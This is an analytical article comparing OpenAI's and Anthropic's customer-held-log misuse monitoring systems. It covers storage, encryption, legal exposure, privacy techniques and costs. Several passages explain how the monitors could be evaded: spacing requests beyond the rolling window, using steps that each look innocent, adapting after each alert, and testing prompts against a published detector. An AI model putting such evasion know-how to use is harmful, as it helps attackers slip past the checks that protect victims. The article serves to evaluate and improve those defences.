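Businesses that distrust a provider's staff may still be able to use its services. Since autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered systems in which the customer stores its own conversations, and the provider's software, rather than its employees, checks them for misuse. OpenAI began introducing its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 22 September. Anthropic's is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the replacement for its unpopular log rule. Because the software still has to read the text, both systems protect customers better against curious employees than against a government that can give the provider orders.

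### How the two systems handle a conversation

To use PSP with zero data retention, a customer first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's setup guide by the consultancy Convective, describes the next steps. A classifier checks each prompt and answer. If the classifier refers the exchange for closer review, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's storage for 30 days, during which the customer must not delete it. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are but no copy of them.

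Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI says its staff see only the category and severity. The staff use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can send them the conversation as part of an appeal.

EFS puts prompts and answers in the customer's cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Software reads a "rolling window" of recent traffic and looks for stolen credentials or for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons. It describes anything suspicious in a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations itself. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud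 company rather than Anthropic runs the monitoring.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, wrote that EFS lets customers keep prompts "on their own servers", but customers usually rent space on servers owned by Amazon or Google.

The table compares the two systems with the older arrangements. The EFS entries are for a customer who has turned on all three options: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review.

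| | 30-day retention | Plain zero data retention | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | All prompts and answers | None | Exchanges that the classifier or sampling rule picks | Prompts and answers |
| Location | Provider's servers | Nowhere | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Encryption keys | Usually the provider's | Not needed | Customer's, if it turns them on | Customer's |
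| What the software can compare | Many sessions and accounts | One exchange at a time | Related exchanges | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged text, under restrictions | Classifier results | Category and severity | No text; Anthropic does not say what else |
| Who investigates | The provider | Nobody, since no text remains | The customer | The customer |

It is unclear how far back EFS looks. Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window when it announced EFS, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An attacker who knew the length could space out requests to avoid detection. Reports also differ on how long customers must keep their logs. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that customers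 would still have to keep 30 days of logs, but The Stack wrote that they could follow their own retention policies.

### Following one attack through each system

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of an attack that PSP should catch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from an honest researcher, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

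Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to ask about a weakness on a Monday, remote access on Thursday and security tools the following Tuesday. With ordinary 30-day retention, the provider's software can link the three sessions. A reviewer can then read them, see which company the thief is targeting, and warn that company and the bank. With plain zero data retention, the classifier checks one question at a time and the provider discards each before the next arrives, so the classifier will probably miss the attack.

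With PSP, the result depends on which exchanges reach the bank's storage. Let *q* be the chance that the classifier or the sampling rule picks a given exchange. If the software needs at least two of the three to recognise the pattern, and each is picked independently, the chance that it has enough is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. That is about 3% when *q* is 0.1, 50% when *q* is 0.5, and 90% when *q* is 0.8. PSP should therefore work well when each step looks slightly suspicious. It could easily miss an attack whose steps all look entirely innocent, which is the kind that most requires a history. OpenAI can reduce this problem by having the classifier refer exchanges on very weak suspicion, but more harmless text would then be stored.

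With EFS, all three exchanges should be in the bank's storage, but the first and last are eight days apart, so a seven-day window would miss the link between them. If the window is long enough, the bank's security team receives a Safety Case, finds that none of its employees asked the questions, and cancels the stolen key. The bank may be better at this than Anthropic would be, because it knows its staff and what they are working on. But someone has to read the alerts promptly. The criminals who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours would have finished before a team that checks its alerts every morning saw anything.

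### When the customer is the attacker

Both systems work best when the customer is a victim or has a dishonest employee, and less well when the customer itself is a criminal group or a front for an intelligence agency.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account, but it has to decide without knowing whether the customer is attacking a hospital or has been hired to test its defences. In the earlier illustration of a misuse detector, only about 14% of flags were right even after a second automated check. If OpenAI suspended accounts on evidence of that quality, about six in seven of the sessions that led to a suspension would be harmless. It could ask the customer for the conversations, but an attacker would refuse or send a misleading selection.

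OpenAI also has the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer. Under this option, which its developer guide calls Safety Retention, staff may read text that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, so an attacker would know when to stop or move to another service.

With EFS, the flags go "directly to the customer". Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it receives a copy or a count of them, or what it would do if a customer ignored them. A criminal customer could use the flags to improve an attack by dividing the task differently after each Safety Case and retrying until the flags stopped.

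Anthropic's older safeguards still check individual requests. The company can also look for unusual patterns in metadata, act on a victim's report, and choose which organisations may use EFS. It reportedly kept the right to cancel the arrangement too. These measures might be enough for a long-established bank, but a hacker who sets up a plausible company and passes the eligibility check could be much harder to catch.

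Software companies that build products on Claude pose a more common difficulty. Anthropic says it is working to support such products under EFS, but a flag about a user might then go to a company that knows little about the user and earns money from them. That company would need its own investigators and a reason to act on their findings.

Sending alerts to customers also changes who can call the police. If only the customer's reviewers may see a conversation, Anthropic's staff could not read a threat of violence in it, so they could not report it. An employer might know whether the employee was joking, but it might also prefer to dismiss the person quietly instead of calling the police.

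### What customer-held keys protect

Customer-managed keys are encryption keys that the customer holds, and nobody can read the stored data without them. According to OpenAI's description of its general key service, OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the customer's content, and a master key in the customer's key management system then encrypts the data key. To read the content later, OpenAI's software needs the customer's system to decrypt the data key.

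The customer can refuse by withdrawing permission. OpenAI says it replaces the data keys it uses for decryption every hour, so its software might still be able to read stored content for up to an hour after permission is withdrawn. PSP may handle keys differently.

This protects customers against a thief who copies the encrypted files and an employee who opens them without the customer's key. It can also frustrate an order for the files if the customer keeps the master key on its own equipment. The protection is weaker if a customer stores its logs with Amazon and keeps the key in Amazon's key service, because Amazon then runs both the storage and the system that can decrypt the logs.

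Encryption keys don't protect a conversation while the model is answering, and they can't limit what the monitoring software does once it has permission to decrypt. The customer's records may show when the software opened a file, but not whether it searched for malware or for a journalist's name. If the customer withdraws permission to prevent improper searches, legitimate monitoring stops too, and the provider may reasonably refuse to continue the service.

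### Could a government order the provider to copy the text?

A government that wants a customer's future conversations can get them without the monitoring software by ordering the provider to copy prompts as they arrive, before any encryption for storage. Section 702 requires companies to give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to carry out an order, and the American wiretap law requires similar help in criminal cases. The customer probably wouldn't find out. Plain zero data retention has the same weakness, because a promise to delete text after processing doesn't prevent a court from ordering the provider to copy it during processing.

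It is less certain that an American court could make a provider rewrite its monitoring software to look for something new. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. Weeks before the FBI dropped the case, another judge had rejected a similar request. In 2020 a German court ordered the encrypted email service Tutanota to build a function for copying one user's incoming messages before encrypting them.

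Changing an AI monitor might be easier than weakening a phone's security. The provider already runs software that reads conversations and sorts them into categories, and updates those categories as new threats appear. A court might see adding one more category as a small burden.

The exception for suspected child abuse images shows that the system can already send selected content to people. OpenAI applies this exception under PSP as well. Few people would object to it, but with the exception in place, the provider could not plausibly tell a court that copying selected files is technically impossible.

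PSP and EFS protect past conversations better than 30-day retention by the provider, which lets the authorities obtain them without involving the customer. If the customer holds both the text and the key, the authorities normally have to go to the customer, which can hire lawyers and challenge the order. But the customer is worse off than under plain zero retention, because it now stores up to 30 days of conversations that would not otherwise be kept. An employee whose chats are stored there may fear the employer, or the employer's own government, more than Anthropic.

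A court could also decide that the provider controls the stored conversations, even though the customer owns the storage. The provider's software has permission to fetch and decrypt them, so a litigant could argue that they are within the provider's "possession, custody, or control". The provider could reply that the customer can withdraw permission and that the contract between them allows only automated checks. DeepLearning.AI pointed out that neither company had said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

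### Studying groups instead of individuals

Aggregate analysis avoids some of these problems by reporting what many people do without revealing individual conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, an early system for analyzing AI chats this way. A language model extracts the topic and other features from each conversation, and software groups similar conversations into clusters. Another model describes each cluster, leaving out private details. Clio discards clusters with too few people and checks for any remaining personal information.

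Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. To remove the accounts, Anthropic had to trace the conversations back to them, which required a less anonymous version of the system. Clio still had to read stored conversations, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero retention agreements.

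Google later strengthened the privacy protection. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (sysdesign-wiki, 2025) summarises its method. A small language model classifies user data inside protected hardware, and the system releases only totals with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. For its Recorder app, Google set the limit, *ε*, at 1, so adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about *e*, or 2.7.

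That limit makes the method almost useless for catching a particular criminal. If an investigator uses the totals to test whether one user's suspicious chats are among the data, and accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be no higher than about 2.7%. Better software would not help, because any method that could pick out a criminal from the totals could also pick out an innocent person. A provider could still learn that phishing had doubled in a month and direct its other checks accordingly.

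### Hardware that proves which program it runs

Secure hardware can limit what monitoring software does with the text it reads. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. Before sending any data, the user's device uses a process called remote attestation to check which program is running there. The chip returns a signed fingerprint of the program, and the device compares it with a public list of approved versions. If it matches one, the device encrypts the data so that only that program can open it.

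Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system for AI features in the messaging app, using protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia. Meta hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the message-summary service. According to NCC Group (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps a log of the approved software images and of fingerprints of the instructions given to the language model. If Meta secretly changed the software for one user, that user's device should reject the new version unless it was in the log.

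Using this for misuse monitoring could make a secret government order much harder to carry out. The provider could publish the monitoring program's fingerprint and limit the program's output to a category and severity. Customers could then check that the same program was still running before they released the key. A government could order a new version, but the change would appear in the log. Neither company said in its announcement of PSP or EFS that the monitoring runs in this kind of hardware.

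A fingerprint proves which program is running, but customers also need to know what the program does. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open system for running language models in protected hardware, criticises Google's Private AI Compute because outsiders cannot examine its source code or the finished program. It also notes that Anthropic's paper on a similar design gives only a general overview. Full openness has a serious drawback for misuse monitoring, because attackers could test their prompts against a published detector until it no longer flagged them. A provider could instead let independent auditors inspect the secret parts while publishing only those parts' fingerprints, as Meta does with the model's instructions.

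Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, supports using these techniques for safety checks. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the outline of a talk by Tetali, also lists problems they create with appeals, emergencies and software updates. An urgent fix for a new attack can't wait weeks for an audit, but a government could use a fast update process to get its own changes through. Researchers have also extracted secrets from current chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory, which a data centre's operator has the physical access to do.

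Besides checking the code, independent auditors could test whether staff have no access to text, whether alerts are accurate, and how the company responds to government orders that it may lawfully discuss. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems before their release, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An audit can miss a secret order that arrives after the auditors leave, so it would work best combined with hardware that shows when the program changes.

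### What does it cost, and who can use it?

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read, write and move the data. A company that sends a million requests a day would accumulate about 3,000 gigabytes in 30 days if each request and its answer together averaged 100 kilobytes. Storing that much data would cost about $70 a month at a typical price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte, and the other fees might add a few hundred dollars.

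Staff cost far more. If the company received 20 alerts a week and each took half an hour to investigate, staff would spend ten hours a week on them. A large bank already has a team for this work, while a small medical practice may have nobody qualified to judge whether an alert matters. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said of PSP that zero retention moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

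Neither system covers consumers. The Next Web reports that PSP doesn't change the data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and EFS is for organisations. The woman in Lyon gets no new protection, even though her questions about her employer may be as sensitive to her as a bank's files are to the bank. She has no cloud storage account or security team, and sending misuse alerts to individual users would warn the criminals among them. Protected hardware would suit consumers better because it doesn't require them to store or investigate anything.

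### How much detection is lost?

Neither OpenAI's announcement of PSP nor Anthropic's of EFS gives a figure for how much misuse the system catches compared with ordinary 30-day logs. Isak and Dressman's tests suggest that a monitor can work without much of the text, because their tally of attack components detected about as many attacks as a method that stored messages. But they did not test a system that keeps only selected exchanges or sends its alerts to the suspect's own company.

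A provider that couldn't read the data would also be less able to investigate misuse after detecting it. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days in 2025 mapping the Chinese espionage campaign and warning its targets. Under EFS they could not have read the conversations that identified those targets. OpenAI's staff could see that several customers had triggered high-severity alerts for hacking on the same day, but not whether the prompts shared a phrase or a server address. If the customer was the attacker, nobody who could read the text would have a reason to warn the victims.

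OpenAI could estimate the loss using the API traffic it already keeps for 30 days. It could apply PSP's selection rule to those logs, run the same software on the remaining exchanges, and count how many of its confirmed misuse cases still triggered an alert. It could then give one group of investigators the full text and another only the category and severity, and compare how many attackers and honest customers each group banned. Anthropic could run a similar test of EFS with attackers who see every alert and can adapt their methods.
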